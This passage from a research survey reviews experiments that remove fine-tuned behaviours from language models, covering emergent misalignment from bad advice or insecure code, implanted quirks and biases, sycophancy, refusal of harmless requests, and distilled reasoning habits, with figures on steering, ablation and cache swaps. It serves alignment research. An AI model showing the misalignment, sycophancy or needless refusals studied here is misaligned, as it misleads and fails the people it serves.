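The restored feature is most active on the marker that opens an assistant's reply. Strengthening it produced clear, practical advice, while weakening it produced more abstract and whimsical answers. It seems to represent the ordinary style of a chat assistant, much like the direction in the last section that made a base model answer questions. Strengthening the feature might make a model worse at creative writing. The repair may also depend on post-training, because a base model has no established assistant behaviour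 to restore.

A direction taken from the model before the harmful training doesn't always work this well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the misaligned model with an honesty direction from the original reduced the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another, so at least half of the misalignment remained. The steering did strongly affect honesty, with scores of 79.4% and 74.6% on a separate test, well above the original model's 56.3%.

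Ordinary retraining can also remove emergent misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1% in a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found that retraining usually brought misalignment close to zero, whatever task had caused it.

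The repair may not be permanent. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment and protect the model from further bad training. Nadaf attributes the apparent protection to a difference in answer length. Once the team removed that difference, the models could switch back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. Both the quick recovery and the relapses suggest that removal may be easy because fine-tuning changes the behaviour only lightly, whether or not it concentrates the behaviour in a few directions.

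### Whether misaligned models share a direction

Soligo and colleagues found that the misalignment directions from models trained on different bad advice were very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8, and concluded that the models converge on a common representation of misalignment. If this holds generally, developers could use one extracted direction to repair models whose training data they had never seen. Li and colleagues tested this on a wider range of datasets, including insecure code and answers expressing unpopular aesthetic tastes. The table gives the average cosine across layers.

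| Starting model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
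| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The format of the data appears to strongly affect how similar the directions are. Models trained on bad medical advice and on peculiar tastes in music had very similar directions when both datasets used ordinary conversation, even though the topics have little in common. Rewriting the medical advice as code, without changing its content, lowered the similarity.

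Li and colleagues then tried to repair the Olmo model trained on medical advice. It gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction at layer 32 lowered the rate to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

Ablation can increase a behaviour even when the direction has almost no overlap with it. Suppose later layers read misalignment along a direction u, and a researcher ablates a direction d, with both of length one. The readout changes from u·h to

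u·h − (d·h)(d·u)

If d·u is −0.04 and the residual stream has a component of 10 along d, ablating d raises the readout by 0.4. The direction from the insecure-code model might partly represent something about code or writing style that normally suppresses misalignment in the medical model. This is only a possible explanation. The experiment compared ablating each of the two directions only with no ablation, so it doesn't show what ablating an arbitrary direction would have done. The starting rate was also low.

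These findings limit the idea of a shared direction, but they don't contradict the successful transfer from medical advice to extreme sports. Both datasets give conversational advice, and Li and colleagues also found high similarity between datasets of that kind. For removal, it seems safest to extract the direction from the model that needs repairing. This worked in both teams' experiments but requires enough examples of that model's bad answers.

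### A subspace that exists before the harmful training

Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning uses structure already present in the model by extracting the suspected structure before any harmful training. Qwen2.5 14B Instruct first wrote answers under a neutral prompt. It then processed the same answers under two other prompts, one describing a dangerously reckless speaker and the other a careful one. The answers were identical, so the differences in activation reflected only the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference, which form a small subspace.

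The subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical. The expected overlap for random subspaces is 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. Nadaf then combined the subject subspaces into a shared subspace and compared it with one built from differences in writing style. About 82% of the shared subspace lay outside the style subspace, so it doesn't seem to capture only tone.

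Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf deleted the subspace from the residual stream throughout training, the rate was 0%, and average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3. Deleting a random subspace of the same size left misalignment at 27.5%. Adding the original subspace to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while at least 98% remained coherent.

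The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. A measure of how well it had learned to give bad advice fell from 0.90 to 0. That may be acceptable if the goal is to prevent all bad advice, but the result doesn't show that the method can separate a harmful trait from something useful in the same data. Nadaf can't rule out that the intervention removed the model's capacity to take on any character. The measure of narrow learning came from the same alignment scores as the main result, so the fall to zero isn't independent evidence of damage.

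Deleting the subspace after training worked less well, removing only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Soligo and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from some fine-tuned versions of the same starting model. One possible reason is that their direction came from the misaligned model's own answers, whereas Nadaf's subspace came from a model that wasn't yet misaligned. That would support the claim that a tuned model gives researchers a better target. However, this comparison is weak because the two experiments used different fine-tuned models and forms of ablation.

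Nadaf also made three attempts to remove the misalignment by editing the weights, and none worked:

- One edit tried to separate the harmful disposition from the ability to portray a bad character. It reduced the portrayal more than the disposition.
- Another subtracted the part of the weight change that wrote to the subspace. This was only 0.3% of the whole change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment.
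- A third removed the subspace from the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. The edited model became misaligned under the same small push as before, and about 97% of the structure that Nadaf extracted from it lay inside the subspace that the edit had supposedly cleared.

All three edits used the same method to translate an activation direction into weights. Nadaf found that the weight directions overlapped with misalignment about as much as chance would predict, which explains why the edits had so little effect. Other weight edits might succeed. The problem resembles the single rank-1 addition described earlier, where fine-tuning wrote along one direction and later layers turned this into activity along another. Ablating a direction while the model runs may therefore be much easier than permanently removing a behaviour from its weights.

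The timing and form of the intervention can also matter. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, which studied a smaller Qwen2.5 model, steered away from a misalignment direction during fine-tuning instead of deleting that direction. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. A plausible reason is that training compensated for the constant steering.

Nadaf's results all come from one model, and its misalignment was sometimes weak. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code, only 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational framing. Betley and colleagues found the reverse. The subspace also came from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from this experiment whether pretraining created it.

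### Repairing attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (October 2026) looked for the components that carry misalignment in three versions of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the layer 23 activations towards misalignment. Of the 368 heads they tested in each model, three ranked among the top five in all three models.

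They then replaced the outputs of each misaligned model's top five heads with those from the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No intervention | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the selected heads removed 41% of the misalignment in the medical model and about three quarters in the other two. Slightly more answers were coherent than before, and scores on 30 simple mathematics questions changed by at most one question. The misalignment tests used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three datasets contain conversational advice, so finding shared heads doesn't resolve the dispute over whether models trained on code use the same representation.

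In an exploratory experiment, a researcher applied a similar repair to a version of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct trained on bad medical advice. The search covered 784 attention heads and 224 slices of the feed-forward blocks. It added components one at a time if they improved answers to multiple-choice medical questions without lowering a science score too far, and it selected 17 heads. An AI judge then rated answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which method had produced each answer.

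| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Misaligned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads replaced | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction ablated | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The 17 heads were about 2% of the model's heads, so the repair was fairly localised, but the behaviour was too spread out for a single direction to remove it. The heads that mattered were not the ones that fine-tuning had changed most, which is consistent with the last section's evidence that searching for large weight changes can miss the important components. In a misaligned version of Llama 3.1 8B, replacing 14 components raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model.

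This experiment used one training run for each model and tested for bad medical advice, not misalignment on unrelated subjects. It suggests that head replacement can work on a narrow behaviour, but the numbers are too small to establish how well. Putting three safe examples in the prompt worked much better than ablating a direction.

Replacing heads is also easier than deleting them, because the original model supplies good activations for every prompt. However, it requires running both models together. If the selected heads account for most of what fine-tuning changed, replacing them partly restores the original model, much as subtracting the whole weight change would. A better test would train a model on both harmful answers and a useful new skill, then check whether the repair removes the harmful behaviour and keeps the skill. Neither experiment included such a skill.

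### The missing base-model comparison

In these experiments, the starting model has little or no emergent misalignment, so there is nothing comparable to remove from it. Fine-tuning a base model on the same bad advice wouldn't provide the missing comparison, because the result would be another tuned model. The experiments can therefore show that an implanted behaviour can be removed, but not that it is easier to remove than the same behaviour would be if it came from pretraining.

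Prompting a base model to play a villain may be a poor substitute for training misalignment into it. Li and colleagues found that prompted and trained misalignment follow different patterns, at least in chat models. In four models trained on insecure code, questions further from the training data in activation space received less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.75. The correlation was only −0.08 when they told the original models to be evil, and +0.43 when they put eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. This supports the concern in section 1 about comparing a prompt's effect with a trained behaviour.

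Experiments on base models suggest that the underlying representation is easy to find before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a direction for an evil character after only 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining, and adding it to the finished chat model still made the model's answers more evil. But they did not test removing the direction, so the result leaves open whether ablating it in a base model would eliminate harmful behaviour or do more damage elsewhere.

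Researchers could make a fairer comparison by training two copies of a small model on the same general text and the same bad advice. They would mix the advice throughout pretraining for one copy and add it only in fine-tuning at the end for the other. They could adjust the amount of advice until both copies were equally misaligned, extract a direction from each copy's own answers, and compare the damage from removing the same share of misalignment. It could be difficult to make a small model misbehave often enough, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But Haseeb and Tahir's models had only 3 billion and gave misaligned answers to over a quarter of a broader set of 168 questions, so the experiment may not need a large model.

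## Experiments that implant narrow behaviours and look for their traces

Researchers also implant behaviours much narrower than broad misalignment, such as a false belief about baking cakes or a habit of answering in German. They call the resulting models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory animals, and use them to test whether a method for looking inside a model finds what they trained in. Some of these behaviours are very easy to find. This seems to be largely because the training was so narrow, so behaviours that models pick up in ordinary post-training may be harder to find. As in the last section, the model before the implant is nearly always a chat model.

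### A trace on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues fed 10,000 passages of ordinary web text to an original model and to a tuned version of it. The passages had nothing to do with the tuning. At the middle layer, the team subtracted the original model's activations from the tuned model's and averaged the result separately for each of the first five tokens:

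δⱼ = mean of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

Here j is the token's position. If fine-tuning had changed the model only on text about the subject of the fine-tuning, these averages would contain little of interest.

The team interpreted each average using Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt of repeated words so that the model outputs words for what the vector represents. They also used steering, adding the average to the tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests. For a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, the decoded words included "stocks" and "investments". When the team asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer began "Triple the risk to make returns?"

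The study covered 33 tuned models, made from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. At the most informative token position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 decoded words were relevant to the training.

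To test whether the decoded words and steered answers would help someone who didn't know what the training was, the team gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also ask both models a limited number of questions. Another AI model graded the agent's guess about the training from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
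| With traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without traces | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 required little more than identifying the rough topic. For false facts, naming a tenth of the key facts exactly was enough for a 4. The traces therefore revealed the subject of the training much more reliably than what the model had learned about it. Deleting the directions for a subject might also remove useful knowledge of it (see section 2). Without asking any questions, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models.

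For five false facts in two models, Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the pretrained base model instead of those of the chat model. The difference then also included the effects of chat training, a much larger change than the final round of training, but the agent guessed the content of the final round about as well as before.

### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict the documents better by representing "cake" for every input. Training doesn't penalise this, because it includes no texts on other subjects.

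They tested the idea by giving the tuned model the original model's value along the trace direction and leaving the rest of its activations alone. If d is the trace scaled to length one, the new activation is

h' = h_tuned + d(d·h_original − d·h_tuned)

This made three small models worse at predicting their training documents, as the overfitting account implies. The Qwen and Llama models became slightly better at predicting ordinary web text. Gemma 3 1B became slightly worse at it, but no more so than in a control that used differences between random activations.

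The intervention undid part of the training and improved the models' predictions on other text, but this doesn't establish that it cleanly removed the false facts. The team measured only how well the models predicted text, and didn't check whether the false facts persisted in the models afterwards. The improvement may come only from removing a constant bias towards cakes.

The team then kept the 40,000 documents containing the false facts and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of unrelated web text to the training data. Even the smallest addition weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 added samples, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with 80,000, steering with the trace had almost no effect beyond the baseline. Some relevant words remained readable in Qwen3 1.7B throughout.

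Mixing also made the models less likely to adopt the false facts. This reduction was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, where part of the trace may have disappeared because the model learned the false facts less well. In the other two models, the false beliefs weakened less, but the trace still faded.

Experiments on emergent misalignment give clearer evidence that the behaviour does not require a strong trace. Adding unrelated conversations to the harmful training data shrank the trace, but the misalignment persisted, and its rate depended far more on the choice of harmful dataset than on the mixing. Deleting the trace might therefore leave much of the misalignment in place.

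Preventing the trace directly was less successful. The team projected the five trace directions out of the middle layer throughout training, but a substantial trace still appeared in all three models. Nadaf prevented misalignment with a similar intervention, but deleted the directions throughout the network. With only one layer blocked, the model could presumably represent the same information elsewhere. Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA, so the low rank of LoRA's changes doesn't explain the trace.

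### Whether ordinary post-training leaves one too

Ordinary post-training covers many subjects and has many aims, so it does little to make a model represent any one subject constantly. Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions and found no clear trace of the chat training. They found a weak trace in three models adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images, whose training data were more varied than the synthetic documents. They conclude that model organisms may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training.

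This realism objection weakens a common argument that tuning makes behaviours easier to find. An implanted behaviour may be easy to find because researchers trained the model on almost nothing else. Sycophancy learned from a large and varied set of human preferences doesn't have that advantage. However, the test on chat models works by decoding activation differences into words. This works well for a topic such as cakes, but there may be no word for a tendency to agree with the user. Chat training could have concentrated such a tendency in a few directions without leaving a trace that this method can detect.

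In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection by giving small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Six of the seven training methods added the quirk after post-training. For the seventh, they altered part of the public preference data for OLMo 2 1B and repeated the preference-training stage, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else in that stage. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method, because a more frequent quirk would be easier to detect.

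The team then tried to identify the quirks with four interpretability techniques, including steering with activation differences. Quirks from the altered post-training were often among the hardest to identify. No other ranking of the training methods held consistently across quirks, techniques and model families. These results support the objection, but only for models with about a billion parameters.

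Distillation made the quirks even harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 student models on transcripts from teachers that had a quirk, and generally matched students and teachers on how often they showed it. The students were usually far less interpretable than models that had acquired the quirk directly. The researchers applied one technique to all the students and the other three to only some of them. Each student came from a different model family than its teacher, so the result may not hold when the two are closely related. The result is still direct evidence against the idea that distillation makes behaviours easier to locate.

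Narrow training doesn't always leave a readable trace. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B three medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. They scored the models on a scale where 100% means none of the decoded words are relevant to the training. When no other data was mixed into the training, the biased models scored at least 98.9%, while models trained on synthetic documents about cakes scored about 75% to 78%.

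The overfitting account can explain the difference. The medical training graded only the model's choice of answer, and the right choice depended on the patient, so representing the same thing all the time would not have helped.

Unrealistic training can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of the small quirky models and found that one technique revealed the quirk more clearly in models that kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Among their own models, those with better medical accuracy showed clearer signs of the racial bias, while those with better chat quality showed fainter signs of the gender bias. So researchers can't correct for unrealistic training by assuming that it always makes behaviours easier to find.

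### Swapping the stored representation of the prompt

A fine-tuned behaviour could arise while the model processes the prompt or while it writes the answer. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities by swapping part of the computation between an original model and a tuned one.

For each token it processes, an attention layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they take from it. In a standard transformer, the cache is the only route for earlier tokens to influence later ones. If the original model writes an answer using the tuned model's cache of the prompt, any change in behaviour must come from how the tuned model processed the prompt. The reverse swap shows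 whether the tuned model can still produce the behaviour when the original model has processed the prompt.

Loos and Eberle used LoRA to train Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of 12 tasks:

- Four were conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and showing reasoning when told to give only a number.
- Four were dispositions: sycophancy, and misalignment from bad medical, financial or sports advice.
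- Four were capabilities: converting shipping records into a house format, parsing sentences into labelled trees, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words phonetically.

They swapped the part of the cache that covered the prompt without its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the answer as the model wrote it. Swapping more of the cache usually had a larger effect.

| Type of behaviour | Original model with tuned cache | Tuned model with original cache |
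|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Mostly appears | Mostly disappears |
| Dispositions | Appears to a substantial degree | Mostly disappears |
| Capabilities | Mostly does not appear | Mostly survives |

After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did so with its own cache, but did 4.8% of the time when it used the tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer. There were exceptions to the general pattern. Phonetic transcription partly transferred to the original model, and sycophancy depended heavily on how much of the cache the researchers swapped. Record conversion and sentence parsing suffered badly when the original model supplied the cache for the answer as well as the prompt.

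The undesirable behaviours in this experiment were all dispositions, and they mostly transferred with the cache. The original model could express them using its own weights once it received altered representations of the prompt. Loos and Eberle suggest that this kind of fine-tuning acts like learned steering, activating behaviour that the model could already produce. In contrast, the model could show the capabilities only if it used the tuned weights while writing its answer.

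### A few important tokens

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, Loos and Eberle extended the swap one token at a time. After each step, they compared the model's next-word probabilities with those of the original and tuned models, using KL divergence. If D_original and D_tuned are the two divergences, the score is

s = D_original / (D_original + D_tuned)

The score is 0 when the predictions match the original model's and 1 when they match the tuned model's. Divergences of 0.3 from the original and 0.1 from the tuned model give a score of 0.75.

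The score jumped at a few tokens and changed little across most of the user's question. In Qwen2.5, these tokens included the model's name in its standard instructions and the markers that separate the parts of a conversation. The last token of the prompt had a particularly large effect on dispositions. All of these tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning may store a behaviour at tokens that don't vary, much as it seems to make the subject of a uniform dataset constantly present in the activations.

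This localises the behaviour to a position in the text, not to a component of the model. Swapping the cache for one token replaces its keys and values in every attention layer, so the behaviour could still be spread across many heads and directions. The score also measures the model's predictions along a fixed answer, and these may not match what it would write freely.

The swaps did little damage to the text. On the conventions and sycophancy, an AI judge gave the answers average coherence scores of 97 to 99 out of 100. The researchers also searched every answer for repetition and found one serious problem. When tuned models used the original model's cache for the whole prompt and answer, 17% to 41% of their attempts at sentence parsing became repetitive loops. This repetition explains some of the apparent loss of that capability.

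### Stronger training makes the cache less important

The conventions disappeared cleanly only when training was light. The table shows how often Qwen2.5, trained to answer in German, still did so when it used the original model's cache for all but the last token of the prompt.

| Training method | Learning rate | Answers still in German |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 | About 0% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 64% |
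| LoRA | 0.0002 | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.000001 | About 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 60–62% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 97% |

Full fine-tuning gave similar results to LoRA run at about eight times the learning rate. LoRA rank mattered only at learning rates above the default. At a learning rate of 0.00005, German remained in 10% to 17% of answers for ranks up to 8 and in 65% for rank 512.

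Sycophancy followed a similar pattern. When Loos and Eberle swapped the prompt's cache, sycophancy persisted in 45% to 80% of answers from fully fine-tuned models, compared with 9% to 24% from LoRA models at the same learning rate. The swap still reduced misalignment in fully fine-tuned models, from between 5% and 8% to 2% or less.

In the LoRA models trained at higher rates, the tuned cache could still make the original model answer in German, usually in more than 78% of cases. The behaviour had become redundant, since either the cache or the weights could produce it. A researcher who tested only whether the cache transferred the behaviour would conclude that the behaviour was in the cache, then find that replacing the cache didn't remove it. Developers' models may have the same redundancy if they are trained more heavily than the models in these experiments.

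### Detecting, locating and removing

Researchers can detect that a model has had particular training without looking inside it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran an original and a tuned model on unrelated text and counted which words the tuned model favoured most compared with the original. This revealed the subject of the training better than activation differences did, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated material as narrow material. Mixing in unrelated data therefore hides the training from one method but leaves it detectable by another. But a list of favoured words doesn't identify a component to remove, and some of the words may reflect incidental features of the data. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and computer code, one group of favoured words consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from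 the headings of the training documents.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) moves from detecting a behaviour to locating it by searching for features that differ between two models, then steering with them to check that they affect behaviour. When given two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it found no features that passed this check, so it doesn't seem to report differences that aren't there. The cache swaps are stronger evidence of where a behaviour is located, because they can produce it in one model and suppress it in the other.

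Removing only the unwanted behaviour is harder, because replacing the cache undoes whatever fine-tuning changed in the processing of the prompt, good or bad. Loos and Eberle describe earlier work by Zhao and colleagues in which restoring the original cache before the user's question made misaligned models behave well again. The same swap made a model trained to be brief write long answers. Loos and Eberle also cite work by Lin and colleagues, who reused base models' caches in instruction-tuned versions and found that most of the models became more harmful, so the swap can also remove safety training.

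Weakening the entire weight change isn't selective either. In a model biased by patients' ages, biased answers remained about as common when Wang, Bau and Wallace shrank the change to 80% of its size. The bias fell below the level they required of a model organism only at 60% or less. Over the range they tested, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's. Much of the damage from the training therefore seems easier to reverse than the bias.

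The split between dispositions and capabilities suggests a more selective repair. If a company trained a model to parse documents and the model also became sycophantic, using the original model's cache for the prompt might remove the sycophancy and keep the parsing skill. Loos and Eberle trained a separate model for each task, so this remains untested. The repair would probably work less well after heavy training, and would not help if the useful behaviour the model had learned was itself a convention, such as a house style.

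## Studies of distilled reasoning models

Researchers implanted the behaviours in the last two sections on purpose, but distilled reasoning models pick up bad habits while learning something useful. A small model trained on a larger model's written-out reasoning gets better at mathematics, but it may also doubt correct steps, hedge, ramble or repeat itself. Several of these small models started from pretrained base models, so researchers could compare them with those base models instead of with chat models. Few studies have done so, and none has removed the same habit from both a distilled model and its base model.

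### How the students learned and what they overdo

DeepSeek-R1, published in 2025, is an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built it through several stages of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The company then used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters to reason like R1. The resulting models are called DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The 8B model is built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the 14B and 32B models are built on the base versions of Qwen2.5.

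*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) compared five of the distilled models with five ordinary models, most of them instruction-tuned, on 100 tasks. The distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, and the others averaged 14.4. More of the distilled models' sentences switched to a different approach (backtracking), expressed uncertainty or tested an example.

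Reflection and backtracking are sometimes useful. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes a disagreement over whether reflection keeps reasoning from collapsing or is mostly superficial. The researchers favour a middle view from Kang and colleagues, who found that reflection rarely changes the final answer but that training on text containing it makes a model's first attempt more accurate. The undesirable behaviour is therefore the excess: backtracking from a sound approach, hedging about a correct step, continuing after settling the answer, or repeating the same text in a loop. An activation direction for backtracking in general doesn't distinguish needless from useful backtracking.

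Reasoning habits may also be most of what distillation teaches. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on reasoning that ended in wrong answers. These students reached 97.7% of the mathematical accuracy of students trained on reasoning that ended in right answers. Students also improved when trained only on problems they could already solve. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from learning to organise reasoning, not from learning facts. Their teacher was a small Qwen3 model, not R1. If the conclusion holds for R1's students, the wanted and unwanted habits come from the same text, which would make them harder to separate than a false belief about cakes.

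### Directions for backtracking and hedging

To find directions for particular habits, Venhoff and colleagues collected reasoning from three R1 students on 500 tasks, such as riddles and probability problems. GPT-4o divided each response into steps and gave each step one of six labels:

- restating the task
- deduction
- recalling knowledge
- testing an example
- expressing uncertainty
- backtracking

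For each label, they computed the difference in mean activations between the labelled steps and the full dataset, which gave a candidate direction u at every layer. They included the token just before each step, where the activations may already reflect which kind of step comes next.

To choose a layer, they used attribution patching, a cheap approximation to the patching described in section 4. If L measures the model's output and a is the activation, the estimated effect of adding u is

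ΔL ≈ u · (∂L/∂a)

The gradient ∂L/∂a gives the effect on L of a very small change in each coordinate of a, so one calculation replaces a separate model run for each layer. The directions with the largest effects were in the middle layers, apart from some very early ones that mostly reflected particular words.

On 50 new tasks, adding the direction for backtracking or uncertainty increased that habit in all three student models, and subtracting it reduced the habit. The two directions overlapped moderately, which makes sense if models often express doubt before changing course. Subtracting one direction might therefore also reduce the other habit.

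The experiment shows that researchers can strengthen or weaken each of these habits with a single direction. It is much weaker evidence that they can remove the habits without side effects. Venhoff and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers remained correct, and they report that GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled steps. They also scaled each direction to the length of the model's average activation, which is a large change, and didn't test a random direction for comparison. They counted habits in the ordinary models but didn't steer those models, so the study can't show whether the habits were easier to control in the distilled ones.

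### A backtracking direction from the base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) steered a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also used the R1 student, a version of it fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The student wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The team then ran these solutions through both models and computed a difference-in-means direction from each model's activations.

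The best activations came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence, and from the tenth of 32 layers. A direction from that position is more likely to represent whatever leads the model to write "wait", rather than the word itself.

The team then added each direction to each model and measured the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm".

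| Source of direction | Added to base model | Added to distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | Strong increase |
| Distilled model | No backtracking | Strong increase |

The backtracking direction from the base model worked about as well in the student as the student's own, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The base-model direction didn't directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it must have worked through later layers. Directions for deduction or restating the problem had much less effect. Random noise also made the student write "wait" noticeably more often, though less than the backtracking direction did.

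Ward and colleagues call this repurposing. The base model already represents something along this direction but doesn't backtrack in response to it. After distillation, later layers use the same signal to trigger backtracking. The signal might be a more abstract concept that the two models use differently. Xu's directions for analogies similarly had little effect until after instruction tuning.

Repurposing shows why two of the claims in section 1 should be treated separately. A researcher can find the direction about as well in the base model as in the student, so distillation gives no clear advantage in finding it. However, the example texts came from the student, and a researcher with only the base model would have had few examples of backtracking to work from. Backtracking exists only in the student, so there is nothing to remove from the base model.

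Removing the direction from the student could still disrupt other behaviour. The direction is active across most of the student's text, including passages with no backtracking, and the student sometimes backtracks when it is inactive. Deleting it would change the activations at nearly every token and might still leave some backtracking. If the base model used the signal for something else, the student may depend on that use too. Removing only the new connection between the signal and backtracking would be more precise, but the study didn't locate that connection. The experiments also tested producing backtracking in one student, which doesn't guarantee that deleting the same direction would remove it (see section 1).

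### Steering base models towards reasoning

A single backtracking direction may not be enough to make a base model reason. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried several directions. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, then trained a direction for each kind that made the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next token.

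The base model then solved problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which kind of step came next, and the researchers added that direction to the base model. They measured success by the share of the accuracy gap that steering closed:

(steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table gives their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The models in the first four rows learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and those in the next four were distilled from R1. QwQ had both kinds of training.

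| Reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model's score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
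| R1-Distill 14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ 32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled models, although their results for the three tests average about 8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, whereas distillation also adds new ones.

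Some of this contrast arises because the small distilled models were far more accurate than the small models trained by reinforcement learning, which left steering a larger gap to close. The 32B models avoid this problem because they share a base model and reached similar scores. Steering that base model added about 21 points with directions from the model trained by reinforcement learning and about 5 with directions from the distilled one. The contrast therefore seems real, but Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have been worse at finding directions for distilled models.

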